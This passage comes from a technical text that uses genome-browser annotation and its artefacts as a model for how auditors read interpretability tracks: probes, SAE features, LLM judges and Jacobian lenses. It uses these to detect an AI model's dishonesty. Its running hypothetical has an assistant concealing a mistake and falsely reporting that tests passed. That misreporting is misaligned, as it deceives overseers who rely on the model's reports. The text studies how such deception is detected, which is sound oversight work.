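The gene predictor Genscan uses parameters fitted to examples of known genes. Another program fitted to the same examples will tend to miss the same unusual genes and mistake the same gene-like sequences for genes. If a genome browser shows the two sets of predictions as separate tracks, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what either provides alone.

A prediction can also depend on another row of the display. Kent and colleagues note that Fgenesh++ combines sequence patterns with similarity to other known sequences, so the similarity that seemed to support C17001176 may have helped to produce the prediction. The neighbouring candidate rested on ESTs and mouse DNA, and of the two, only its position matches a gene today. This agrees with the calculation, although a single pair of candidates is weak evidence.

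*LAMBDA*, the benchmark for finding prophages (viruses inserted in bacterial DNA), provides a larger test. Its developers scanned 80 bacterial genomes with 17 models. Several of the models were variants of one another, and all were trained on the same sequences to separate phages (viruses that infect bacteria) from bacteria. In 305 places, at least two models predicted a prophage that the reference annotation lacked. The developers reviewed the genes in each place by hand and judged 22 to be likely phages and another 92 to be possible ones.

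Agreement among more models helped, but even where at least ten agreed, fewer than half of the candidates were likely phages. Ten independent tracks that each doubled the odds of a phage would together multiply them by 1,024. *LAMBDA* attributes most of the doubtful cases to other mobile pieces of DNA, which share genes and sequence patterns with prophages, so the models had a common reason to be wrong. Fourteen models supported one of the better candidates, a stretch of about 44,000 bases in *Gordonia iterans*, but its genes were stronger evidence. They included eight for the head of a phage and its packaging, and ten for the tail.

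An audit can easily have the same weakness. Suppose that the behavioural row is blank over a passage where the assistant summarises its work. A language model has labelled an active feature "concealment", an activation verbalizer describes the model as hiding a mistake, and a language model acting as judge flags the passage as evasive. These appear as three separate rows, but if all three tools derive from the same family of language models, they may share a tendency to classify any cautious summary as evasive. Their agreement would then count as only one piece of evidence.

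Auditors can measure how much two judges' errors overlap by testing them on passages where the answer is known. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 80 of 1,000 honest passages. If their errors were independent, they would both flag about 6 of the same passages. If they both flag 43, and each catches 80% of the dishonest passages, the figures match the 50% line of the table above, and a flag from the second judge multiplies the odds that a passage is dishonest by only about 1.7. Using a judge from another developer may help, but models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so auditors still need to measure the overlap.

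Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to describe features of the protein model ESM-2 and to test those descriptions. For each of 1,200 features, they gave Claude about 40 proteins, with database information and the feature's strength in each, and asked for a description. They then gave Claude the description and information about other proteins, and asked it to predict the feature's strength in each. The median correlation between predicted and measured strengths was 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

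This is a fairly good test because the measured strengths come from ESM-2, without Claude's influence. Claude's own judgment that its descriptions sounded plausible would have been very weak evidence. The test is still not fully independent, because Claude used the same database for both jobs and may have learned to predict the feature from the wording of the entries. A description that helps Claude might also be less helpful to a human reader.

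### Evo 2 features beside bacterial annotations

Features of a biological model can themselves be tracks in a genome browser. In February 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released the article *Interpreting Evo 2* with a viewer for features of Evo 2, the DNA language model. The viewer shows the strength of selected SAE features along bacterial genomes, aligned with existing annotations. Some features follow coding sequences, and others follow the genes for tRNA and rRNA, two kinds of RNA that cells use to make proteins. Other features correspond to prophages and to CRISPR elements, in which bacteria keep fragments of viral DNA.

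One example is a region of the *E. coli* genome that contains several tRNA genes and *tufB*, which encodes the protein EF-Tu. A tRNA feature is active at the tRNA genes. Within *tufB*, two other features are active on the DNA that encodes helices and sheets, common shapes that parts of a protein fold into. Goodfire compared these two features with the structure AlphaFold 3 had predicted for EF-Tu with its tRNA.

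The existing genome annotation confirms the coding and tRNA features, so they are rediscoveries, useful mainly for showing that the method works. The helix and sheet features are supported by AlphaFold 3's predictions rather than laboratory measurements. However, AlphaFold 3 was trained on measured protein structures and Evo 2 on DNA alone, so the two models have few obvious reasons to make the same mistake.

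*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the 2025 preprint about the model by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, explains that Evo 2 was trained without labels for genes or other elements. This makes its agreement with the annotations more convincing, because a feature for tRNA genes, for example, can't have copied its boundaries from the tRNA track. Annotations still had an indirect influence, because the developers gave extra weight to DNA in and around genes early in training, and researchers picked out the features by comparing them with annotations.

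The same preprint contains a track that is much less independent. Brixi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise exons from Evo 2's activations and plotted its scores along the human gene STOML2. The classifier learns from labelled exons, so if the labels omit a certain kind of exon, it may omit that kind too. Similarly, if a dishonesty probe were trained on one judge's labels, its agreement with that judge would be poor evidence that the judge is right.

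The preprint suggests using features to find unannotated prophages. Because the prophage feature performed unevenly in *LAMBDA*, someone would have to check each candidate.

### Missing labels in a protein database

Simon and Zou used features to find gaps in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. They looked at proteins where a feature was strongly active but its usual annotation was missing, cases that count as false alarms when scored against the database.

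One ESM-2 feature responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins in which the feature was highly active had the Nudix annotation. In the exception, the sequence around the active position closely resembled the labelled examples, and Simon and Zou found a reference to a Nudix motif for the protein in InterPro, another database. Another feature covers about 80 amino acids in a domain called peptidase S1, which occurs in enzymes that cut other proteins. It was active in a protein without the label, and InterPro listed the domain for that protein too.

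InterPro confirmed that each motif or domain is somewhere in the protein, but not that it lies exactly where the feature is active. It also recognises protein families by characteristic sequences, the sort of pattern ESM-2 learns, so a lookalike sequence could cause errors in both. An experiment on the protein would be stronger evidence. Still, if an unlabelled protein has an active feature, a matching sequence and an InterPro entry, Swiss-Prot is very probably missing a label. A database reviewer could check such a case in minutes.

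Another proposal has less support. One feature is active in bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one annotated protein, it is active next to the sites that bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Simon and Zou used the feature's active positions to suggest binding sites in related proteins that lack these labels. No other database confirmed the suggested sites, and Simon and Zou say they need further validation.

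Claude's description of the feature also identifies these enzymes, but it adds no evidence that they bind anything at the proposed positions. Claude had read the database's text about the proteins, and for most of them that text was the only sign in the database that they belong to this group. A laboratory could test the proposed positions by changing the amino acids there and measuring whether the enzyme still binds the sugar compound.

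## Catching errors with conflicting tracks and lists of known artefacts

Biologists can use the same tracks that lead them to a new gene to find errors in existing annotations. An error may appear as a conflict between two tracks that should agree, a peak at the same place in several tracks that should be unrelated, or a summary that the raw measurements drawn below it don't support. When an error recurs at the same places, biologists can list those places in a separate track.

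### Gene-disabling variants in exons that cells rarely use

Some variants should disable a gene, for example by putting a stop signal partway through its protein-coding sequence. Annotation software finds them by comparing each variant with gene models, which record where the exons of each version of a gene start and end. In *Advanced variant classification framework reduces the false positive rate*, Singer-Berk, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2023) manually checked 1,113 such variants that had already passed an automatic filter. The variants came from gnomAD, a database of variants in the general population, and lay in 22 genes that cause disease only when both copies fail.

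Two curators examined each variant independently, using the UCSC Genome Browser among other tools, and settled disagreements in a group. They judged that 304 of the variants (27.3%) probably do not disable the gene and were unsure about another 42.

For 13.2% of the 304 variants, the deciding evidence was a conflict between a gene model and an expression track. The gnomAD website shows how much of a gene's RNA includes each base. If the average across an exon's bases is below 20% of the gene's maximum, most of the RNA leaves that exon out, and cells can make the protein without it. This conflict was the main problem in HADH, where the curators rejected 24 of 33 variants.

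Gene models can also conflict with each other. Two versions of a gene may share an exon but end it at different bases, so one box on the screen extends past the other. A variant in this overhang affects only the longer version, and the curators assumed that cells could still use the shorter one. Overhangs and a few similar cases were the sole reason for only 1.6% of the rejections. The most common reason (32.6%) was a stop signal in the last exon, which usually shortens the protein slightly instead of eliminating it. Another 13.8% of the rejected variants were in runs of one repeated letter, where laboratory copying often introduces errors.

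A conflict shows that something is wrong but not which track is at fault. The expression data came from deceased adults, so an exon that looks unimportant may matter in an embryo. Singer-Berk and colleagues compared their verdicts with ClinVar, a database of clinical classifications. Of the 125 rejected variants with a ClinVar entry, 12.8% were listed as benign, compared with 0.6% of those the curators upheld. This supports the curators, but ClinVar listed 89 of the 125 as disease-causing. Some of these variants may cause disease in another way. Other listings may repeat the original mistake, because under the usual guidelines a predicted gene-disabling variant needs little further evidence to count as disease-causing.

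The share of false annotations also depends on the gene. When a single disabled copy of a gene causes severe disease, few people with a real disabling variant appear in a general database, while sequencing errors can occur in anyone's data. Of 403 variants in such genes, 66.5% were rejected. *Exploring penetrance of clinically relevant variants in over 800,000 humans* reports a later review of 734 variants in 77 such genes, which found an explanation for the apparent absence of disease in 701 cases (95%). The true share could be somewhat lower, because reviewers who expect to find an explanation may accept a weak one.

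In a language model, the nearest equivalent of a rarely used exon is a feature that is active but hardly affects the output. A row showing how much removing the feature changes the next-token predictions would serve as the expression track. If a "concealment" feature is strong at "passed" but removing it doesn't change the predictions, an auditor has reason to doubt that it matters there.

### Unrelated proteins that peak at the same genes

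ChIP-seq can map proteins as well as histone marks. An antibody that sticks to a chosen protein pulls it out of the cell extract, along with the DNA attached to it. Teytelman, Thurtle and colleagues (2013), in *Highly expressed loci are vulnerable to misleading ChIP localization*, applied the method to Sir2, Sir3 and Sir4, three yeast proteins that keep genes switched off. All three showed peaks at 238 places in highly active genes, where there was no obvious reason to find silencing proteins. Published data for two unrelated proteins, Ste12 and Cse4, showed peaks at the same places. Ste12 regulates genes, and Cse4 is normally found at the centromere, the part of a chromosome that cells pull on to separate it from its copy.

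Teytelman and colleagues suspected that the method had produced the five matching rows, which a reader could mistake for evidence of a large protein complex. They repeated the experiment with GFP, a fluorescent protein that has no natural role in yeast, and its signal peaked at the same places. When they switched on a set of genes called GAL, the GFP signal at those genes rose, so the signal followed gene activity. The peaks also appeared in a measurement that did not involve sequencing, which pointed to the antibody step as the source of the error.

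Standard quality checks can miss this problem. In fruit flies, four antibodies against two proteins gave signals at the same set of about 3,000 places. This met the field's guidelines, which call for consistent results from two independent antibodies. *Active promoters give rise to false positive 'Phantom Peaks' in ChIP-seq experiments* reports that repeating the work in mutant flies that lacked the proteins produced the same profiles. Although the antibodies differed, every experiment shared the step of pulling DNA out of the cell extract.

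An auditor can build an equivalent of the GFP control by training a probe on shuffled labels. Shuffled labels give the probe no real feature to learn, so a token where it scores high is probably one where many probes score high. The equivalent of the mutant fly is a copy of the model that never learned the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. If a concealment probe gives the same profile in this copy and the original, it is responding to something other than concealment.

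Another useful row would count how many unrelated probes exceed their thresholds at each token. Suppose that 20 probes, for properties such as "French" and "medical advice", each give false alarms on 1% of tokens. If the errors were independent, five or more false alarms would coincide at only about 1.4 tokens in a million. A transcript with dozens of such tokens would have places where the probes share a fault.

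### Checking variant calls against the sequencing reads

Cancer researchers look for somatic variants, mutations that arose in a patient's body and are present in the tumour but not in normal tissue. Programs called variant callers list candidates. A reviewer then examines them in the Integrative Genomics Viewer (IGV), a genome browser that can show the individual DNA fragments, or reads, behind each candidate.

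*Standard operating procedure for somatic variant refinement of tumor sequencing data* (Barnell, Ronning and colleagues, 2018) describes the screen in IGV, a genome browser. The tumour and the normal tissue each have a track below a ruler. Each track has a graph of the number of reads at every position, with the reads shown as bars underneath. IGV highlights any base that differs from the reference. In one example, many of the tumour reads have a T where the reference has a G.

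The reviewer looks for patterns the variant caller missed. Ainscough (2017), in *Knowledge Driven Approaches and Machine Learning*, describes a variant with ten supporting reads, seven of which also disagree with the reference at several other positions. Those seven probably come from elsewhere in the genome, which leaves three credible reads. A variant is also doubtful if all its supporting reads run in the same direction, or if it appears only at the ends of reads, where sequencing errors are more common.

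Reviewers record one of four verdicts and can add any of 19 standard tags to explain it. Ainscough collected 41,000 reviewed calls from 440 tumours:

| Verdict | Meaning | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatic | a real mutation of the tumour | 18,381 | 45% |
| Ambiguous | too little evidence either way | 10,643 | 26% |
| Fail | probably an artefact | 8,854 | 22% |
| Germline | also present in normal tissue | 3,122 | 8% |

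Reviewers kept fewer than half of the computer's proposals. Review is slow, at 70 to 100 variants an hour for an experienced reviewer, and reviewers often disagree. In *Standard operating procedure for somatic variant refinement of sequencing data* (2019), the journal version of Barnell and colleagues' work, four people classified variants before and after reading the written procedure. Their average accuracy, judged by separate sequencing, rose by 16.7%, and agreement between them rose by 12.7%, without their taking significantly longer. Four people is a small sample, and practice may account for part of the gain, but written criteria take little enough effort to be worth adopting anyway.

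The instructions given to reviewers also matter. In another experiment, Ainscough's reviewers examined known cancer mutations that earlier analyses might have missed, and passed any variant that seemed worth testing. New sequencing confirmed only 49 of 253. With such lenient instructions, review can select candidates for a better test but can't replace that test. Review was still much cheaper, at about $2.37 per patient compared with about $322 for the new sequencing.

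Ainscough also trained a neural network to reproduce the verdicts. It scored 0.96 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The later journal article, *A deep learning approach to automate refinement of somatic variant calling*, reports that the model also accurately predicted which variants separate sequencing would confirm. This result matters more because a model that only imitates reviewers would copy their mistakes. Even so, *Tutorial for variant interrogation in tumor samples*, from February 2026, still describes manual review as essential.

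Auditors could adopt the four verdicts almost unchanged. "Somatic" would mean that a behaviour is real and new in the model under audit, and "germline" that an earlier version of the model already had it. Tags could include "first token", "chat marker" and "large SAE error". To reach a verdict, the auditor would need to read the evidence behind a coloured cell: the surrounding text, the command log and, because labels can mislead, the passages used to label the feature.

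The display can also create an artefact. Barnell and colleagues warn that IGV's option to show only a sample of the reads, which speeds up loading, can make all the reads supporting a variant appear to run in one direction when the full data include both. Sampling can also hide rare variants entirely. A browser that shows 20 of the 5,000 passages where a feature is active carries the same risk, so it should include a note on how the 20 were selected.

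### How the ENCODE blacklist works

Some false signals in ChIP-seq come from the reference assembly. If a repeated sequence occurs 50 times in a person's genome but only once in the assembly, reads from all 50 copies map to that one position and produce a tall peak there, whichever protein the experiment targets.

The ENCODE project at first listed such places by hand. Amemiya, Kundaje and Boyle (2019), in *The ENCODE Blacklist*, automated the work:

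1. Collect control experiments, in which researchers sequence the DNA without first pulling out a protein.
2. Divide the genome into overlapping windows of 1,000 bases. In each, count the reads, corrected for how much of the window reads can match uniquely, and separately count the reads that match several places.
3. Put the experiments on a common scale and take the median for each window, so that one unusual cell line or failed experiment has little influence.
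4. Flag windows in the top 0.1% for either count.
5. Extend each flagged region through neighbouring windows that are in the top 1% or where no read can match uniquely. Join regions less than 20,000 bases apart.

In ENCODE's data for the 2009 human assembly, 582 million of 2.5 billion reads (23%) fell in the listed regions. In some experiments the share was as high as 87%, and the signal could reach 6,400 times the background. The false peaks also made unrelated tracks look alike. For example, REST, a protein that switches genes off, appeared to share its positions with many proteins that switch genes on. That correlation essentially disappeared after Amemiya and colleagues removed the listed regions.

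The list is now a standard data set in the UCSC Genome Browser. *Exome-wide benchmark of difficult-to-sequence regions using short-read next-generation DNA sequencing* took the list from the browser, along with two other collections of problem regions, and converted the coordinates from the 2009 assembly to the 2013 one. Amemiya and colleagues specifically advise against converting the list this way. Most of the faults are specific to one assembly, and the next assembly repairs some and introduces others. Most annotations can be converted because the gene hasn't changed, but an annotation of an assembly's errors has to be computed again for each assembly.

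### Real signals behind the mask

Researchers usually delete all data from the listed regions, which is safe only if those regions contain no real signal. Amemiya and colleagues acknowledge that about 3% of human protein-coding genes lie in regions that short reads can't map, and that anyone who studies those genes will lose data.

Wall, Ogata and colleagues (2025) began the investigation reported in *Beyond Blacklists* after expected signals went missing at or near the listed regions. On the 2013 assembly, the list covers 227 million bases, about 7% of the genome. Much of this is repetitive sequence around centromeres and at the ends of chromosomes, but the regions also affect cancer genes, including KDM5A and MLH1.

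Wall and colleagues then tried to reproduce the list from the same 250 files and obtained 1,273 regions instead of 636. The new regions contained 97% of the bases in the published list, so the disagreement is smaller than the counts make it seem. The labels were a more serious problem, because the program could record only one reason for each region and defaulted to "High Signal" when the reason was unclear. After they corrected the program, 183 regions turned out to be also hard to map, and these made up 81% of the area of the new list, so the old labels were misleading about why most of that sequence was there.

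Researchers can add the missing repeats to the reference as "sponge" sequences instead of masking regions. Reads from those repeats can then align to the sponge rather than to the wrong part of the genome. The sponge absorbed 49% of 36-base reads but only 6% of 101-base reads, which are easier to place correctly. It reduced the correlations between proteins almost as much as the blacklist did, without excluding any part of the genome in advance. A handmade list that covers less than a third as much of the genome as the blacklist and avoids the cancer genes reduced them much less. But a fall in correlation is an imperfect measure of success, because removing places where two proteins really do bind together would also lower it.

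No single list suits every method. CUT&RUN, another way of mapping proteins on DNA, produces partly different false peaks, so *The CUT&RUN suspect list of problematic regions of the genome* provides a separate, narrower list. Artefacts also vary within ChIP-seq. In yeast that lacked the antibodies' intended targets, *Broadly Applicable Control Approaches Improve Accuracy of ChIP-Seq Data* found outlying signals in 3% to 8% of 500-base windows, and the strongest ones usually differed from one antibody to another.

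A fixed list will therefore miss some artefacts, so experiments also need their own controls. *Optimization of transcription factor binding map accuracy utilizing knockout-mouse models* used mice without the protein under study as controls. The researchers found up to 18 regions like Teytelman and colleagues' in their data, and removed all of them by correcting for the signal in those mice.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

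Some tokens attract a language model's attention regardless of the text. When a layer updates a token's vector, it divides a fixed amount of attention among that token and the earlier ones. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attention sink as the first token, or another token with little meaning, that receives a disproportionate share. The vectors of these tokens usually contain massive activations, a few enormous numbers in fixed positions. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these activations often exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude and occur only in the intermediate layers.

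*Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that tokens 0, 20 and 21 were attention sinks in a version of Llama 3.2-3B that transcribes speech from sound and video. At layer 5, all three had massive activations in the same entries of their vectors, which the paper traces back to layer 2.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains how the two phenomena are connected. Before computing attention, the model rescales each vector to a standard size. If one number in a vector is a thousand times larger than the rest, rescaling shrinks the rest almost to zero and produces nearly the same vector whatever the token or text. The model can then learn to direct later tokens' spare attention to that vector.

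The origin of the large numbers is less settled. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they appear abruptly in one layer and keep a stable direction after that. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026) traces them to a single number in the input to one part of the network, and reports that an explanation from earlier that year holds for only a few models. A browser can still mark the affected tokens, because the large numbers are easy to detect.

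A small calculation shows how they could mislead an auditor. Suppose that a vector has 4,000 numbers of about size 1, except for one that equals 2,000. A probe with a weight of only 0.01 on that entry gains 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 before the final squeeze, and σ(20) is practically 1. The probe would report dishonesty at the first token of every transcript, and so would a probe for French with a similar weight. Comparing vectors is no safer. If two such vectors have the same large entry and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is about

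2,000² / (2,000² + 4,000) ≈ 0.999

so they look almost identical.

Massive activations are a real part of the model's computation, much as the yeast genes really were highly active. The error is to conclude from them that the model represents dishonesty or French at those tokens. One remedy, similar in spirit to the sponge, is to leave these tokens out of the training data or limit the size of any single entry in an activation vector before training a probe.

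### SAE features that are active on many tokens

In the SAE from the first section, about 50 of 65,000 features are active at any token, so the average feature is active on 0.08% of tokens, or one in 1,300. If a browser labels features as dense when they are active on at least 10% of tokens, a dense feature is active at least 130 times as often as the average one.

Such a feature will overlap with almost any label. If it is active on 40% of tokens, it will appear by chance in nearly every passage an auditor opens. But its enrichment for a rare label can't exceed 100% / 40% = 2.5, even if it is active on every token with that label. It might therefore be at the top of a screen that sorts features by strength, but it would be near the bottom if the screen sorted them by enrichment.

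Researchers disagree about whether dense features are noise. SAE training is meant to produce features that are rarely active, so a feature that is active all the time looks like a failure of the method. Sun and Stolfo (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many dense features reflect something in the model. They found that dense features tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. This makes sense if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative, because an SAE normally can't give a feature a negative strength and so needs one feature for each sign. If the quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two will be active at almost every token.

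Sun and Stolfo's strongest evidence comes from retraining. They removed the part of activation space that the dense features span and trained new SAEs on what was left. If training itself created dense features, new ones should have appeared, but few did. The density therefore seems to come from the model's activations.

The experiment doesn't show that every dense feature would help an auditor. Sun and Stolfo sorted them into classes, including features that track position in the text, parts of speech, or the model's uncertainty about the next token. Another class reconstructs principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Such a feature may be needed to rebuild the activation and still have no useful label. An uncertainty feature could help, for example if it were strong just before the assistant claimed that the tests had passed.

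### An artefact track for activations

An artefact track for a language model can partly follow ENCODE's method. The developer runs the model on a large set of control texts unrelated to the audit, measures every layer, and uses medians to keep any single text from skewing the result. The controls should include chats, code and program output, because sink positions may depend on the format.

The recipe relies on a faulty region of the human assembly having the same coordinates in every experiment, but token numbers don't carry over between transcripts. For tokens, the track has to store rules and apply them to each transcript. Only the list of dense features can stay fixed, and only for one SAE. The thresholds below are suggestions that a developer would have to adjust to fit the control texts.

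| What to mark | Suggested rule | What the browser does |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | One entry exceeds 1,000 times the vector's median size | Shades the token at the affected layers |
| Attention sink | The token gets over 30% of later tokens' attention, on average | Shades the token at the affected layers |
| Dense feature | Active on over 10% of control tokens | Hides the row by default and gives the feature's class |
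| Shared probe fault | At least 5 of 20 unrelated probes exceed their thresholds | Shows the count above the probe rows |

Each mark should list every reason that applies, which would avoid the error Wall and colleagues found in the blacklist program. The browser should shade suspect tokens and leave their data in place. Sinks often fall on tokens with little meaning, so a mask might include the markers between the turns of a chat. Given what Minder and colleagues found at these markers, deleting all of them could remove the effect of chat training that an auditor was looking for.

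An auditor should report results with and without the shaded tokens. If a dishonesty probe exceeds its threshold on 50 tokens and 44 of them are shaded, the finding depends on the other six, which the auditor should check first against the transcript and the command log.

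## Concept annotations for activations

A concept row combines a number computed from an activation with a description of what the number means. The number is usually easy to reproduce, but the description is a hypothesis, and many errors in concept rows are errors in the description.

Researchers can annotate activations by starting from a list of concepts and looking for activations that match each one, or by asking a language model to describe the activations. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) points out that a fixed list may miss representations that nobody thought to include. Free descriptions avoid that limit, but there is no reference annotation to score them against.

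### Two early displays with reference labels

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) presents a viewer for an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold. The program finds the numbers in the hidden state that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase, then searches the corpus for other phrases where the same numbers are high. It stacks these phrases in rows and can colour each word by its part of speech. If nearly all the matches are noun phrases, the user can hypothesize that those numbers track noun phrases. The part-of-speech labels are independent evidence for this because they aren't derived from the hidden state.

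Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did something similar for image-recognition networks in *Network Dissection*, with pixels as the coordinate system. They had a large collection of images in which people had outlined about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, grass and stripes. For each unit of the network, they found the level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, marked everything above that level, and compared the marks with the outlines of each concept:

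IoU = (pixels in both) / (pixels in either)

A unit was labeled with the concept that had the highest IoU (intersection over union), if that IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is low, equivalent to 0.08 on the F1 score used for genome tracks, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For example, a unit could be labeled "lamp" with a precision and a recall of 8% each.

Both designs need reference labels that cover the whole data set. Part-of-speech labels are easy to supply for any text, but no comparable collection exists for concealment or dishonesty, so most current concept rows rely on labels that somebody writes afterwards.

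### SAE features and ICA components

To compute the strength of one SAE feature at one token, software multiplies the activation *x* by the feature's encoder vector *w*, adds an offset *b*, and replaces negative results with zero:

*f* = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

If *b* is −5, an activation with *w* · *x* = 7.2 gives a strength of 2.2, and one with *w* · *x* = 4 gives zero. The row is therefore blank for most tokens, including some where the activation points weakly in the feature's direction.

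In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The active features together explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the feature rows would leave out up to about a third of it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

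SAEs also take a lot of storage and computing power to train. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that took about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. For a first look that uses less of both, they propose independent component analysis (ICA), a much older statistical method. ICA searches for directions along which the distribution of activations least resembles a bell curve. Often, most tokens score near zero along these directions and a few score very high or very low. One million activations per layer were enough to find them.

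An ICA score can be negative, and the two ends of a component may respond to different things, so each end needs its own label. ICA can't find more components in a layer than the layer's activation vectors have dimensions, so it gives a coarser catalogue than an SAE with tens of thousands of features.

The row's labels describe what the model has read so far, whichever method supplies them. Liu and Han give the example of a paragraph that mentions a financial bank and a river bank and ends by contrasting the two. The words after the last "bank" show that it is made of earth, but components labelled "Financial" and "Investment" are still active at that "bank". At that point the model has just read about a bank with accounts and vaults and has not reached the word "earth", though a human annotator who had read the whole sentence would mark the labels as errors.

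### Labels based on the strongest examples

A label based only on a feature's strongest passages may fit only a minority of its marks. Suppose a feature is active on 5,000 tokens, and 99% of the 1,000 strongest activations concern software tests but only 20% of the other 4,000 do. A labeller who reads the top 20 examples has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing only software tests, and would then write "software testing". That label fits 1,790 of the 5,000 marks in the row, or 36%.

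Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They searched several bodies of text for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences from one body of text often suggested a simple concept, but its top sentences from another suggested a different one. This happens partly because each body of text covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so the top sentences depend on which ones it contains.

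Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring language model internals, records where a feature's examples come from. One feature of Gemma 3 27B is labelled as responding to the beginnings of web addresses, and its page lists 238,145 prompts from two collections of chats. An auditor who sees this feature activate in a command log can't assume the label still holds, because the examples came from chats.

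Templeton and colleagues checked feature labels at every activation strength. For each feature, they asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 passages that activated it fitted the label. Passages with strong activations fitted almost perfectly, and those with weak activations fitted less well. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks, and one for transit infrastructure was weakly active in instructions about which holes to use when assembling parts. The researchers had picked features with straightforward meanings, so labels for typical features may fit worse.

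These ratings measure something close to precision, because they include only passages where the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure yield, or how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present. This is a serious gap for an audit, because if a "concealment" feature misses most concealment, a blank row doesn't show that concealment is absent.

Newer scoring methods test whether a label predicts activity. Simon and Zou tested Claude's descriptions this way, using simulation scoring. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses a test called detection, which needs less compute because a language model only has to pick out the passages where the feature is active. A label that fits only the strongest examples will score badly if the passages include weak activations and inactive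 controls.

Liu and Han also tried to disprove each label with new prompts. If the label is correct, one prompt should activate the component and a closely matched one should not. The rank in the table is the component's place among all components at the tested token.

| Label | Prompt | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| After | "The puppy ran after the ball." | −22.7 | 1 |
| After | "The puppy ran through the ball." | +1.5 | 21 |
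| Scientific research, citation | "Smith, J., & Lee, K. (2021)." | −9.5 | 1 |
| Scientific research, citation | The same names and year in an ordinary sentence | −2.1 | 14 |
| Gaming language | Tactical advice for a team game | +21.5 | 1 |
| Gaming language | A sentence of the same form about a dinner | +0.2 | 634 |

Annotators gave a high-confidence label to 127 of 150 components drawn at random from three small models. A second expert then tested those 127 labels with new pairs of prompts and judged 121 to be supported and 6 partly supported. This expert also narrowed many of the labels. For example, "Scientific research, citation" became "scientific reference-title final period", which describes only a punctuation mark. The second expert knew the first label when writing the prompts, which may have made the verdicts more favorable than they would have been in a blind test.

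Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens it takes to activate a component. Components that need only a word or two are easy to explain from examples, because the cause is visible in the example, but those that depend on a longer stretch of text are harder. A feature for concealment would probably be hard to label, since the thing concealed may be thousands of tokens earlier.

### Probe scores at single tokens

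Researchers choose a probe's concept in advance, so they don't risk mislabelling it by relying on its strongest examples. A probe can still mislead by picking up the topic of its training examples. A less obvious problem can arise when researchers train a probe on whole passages and then plot its scores token by token. They commonly average each passage's activations into one vector and fit the probe to these averages.

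A linear probe's raw score, before σ, for the average activation of a passage equals the average of its raw scores for the individual tokens. Suppose a passage has ten tokens, nine with a raw score of −1 and one with a raw score of 19. The average is (−9 + 19) / 10 = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the probe correctly classifies the passage as dishonest. In the browser, nine tokens would show 0.27 and one would show almost exactly 1. Training did not teach the probe which token should score high, so the position of that peak is not yet evidence of where the dishonesty occurs.

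An auditor needs some passages with labels for individual tokens to check whether the probe marks the right positions. The auditor can then use held-out passages on new topics to test whether the probe tracks dishonesty or just something that accompanied it in training.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which Okada and colleagues used for their grid, annotates each token with a ranked list of words, so no one has to write a label. As *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains, the method assumes that early activations are arranged the way the model's final output step expects. The words are meaningless where the arrangement differs.

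The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute it once for each layer:

1. Take an activation *x* at some token, and measure how small changes to each of its numbers would change the final-layer vectors at that token and at all later ones. The resulting table of numbers is called a Jacobian.
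2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The average, *J*, no longer depends on any particular text.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual final steps:

word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *x*))

Here norm rescales the vector, *W* is the matrix that turns it into one number per word, and softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. The top words on the list are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

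A browser could show the top word at each token, or the rank of a word that the auditor chooses. For the false report about the tests, an auditor might track the ranks of "fake" and "skipped" across the sentence. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and in the last few layers they show the next word of the output.

The lists contain only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. The lists also don't show how the words relate. For example, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model is counting spiders or legs. Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

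Gurnee and colleagues check a reading by swapping the parts of the activation that correspond to two words and seeing whether the model's answer changes to match. When the swap fails, the original word's signal was usually weak. A word's absence from a reading proves little, because well-practised computations seem to bypass these representations. They studied large production models and don't know how far their findings extend to small ones.

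### Asking questions about an activation

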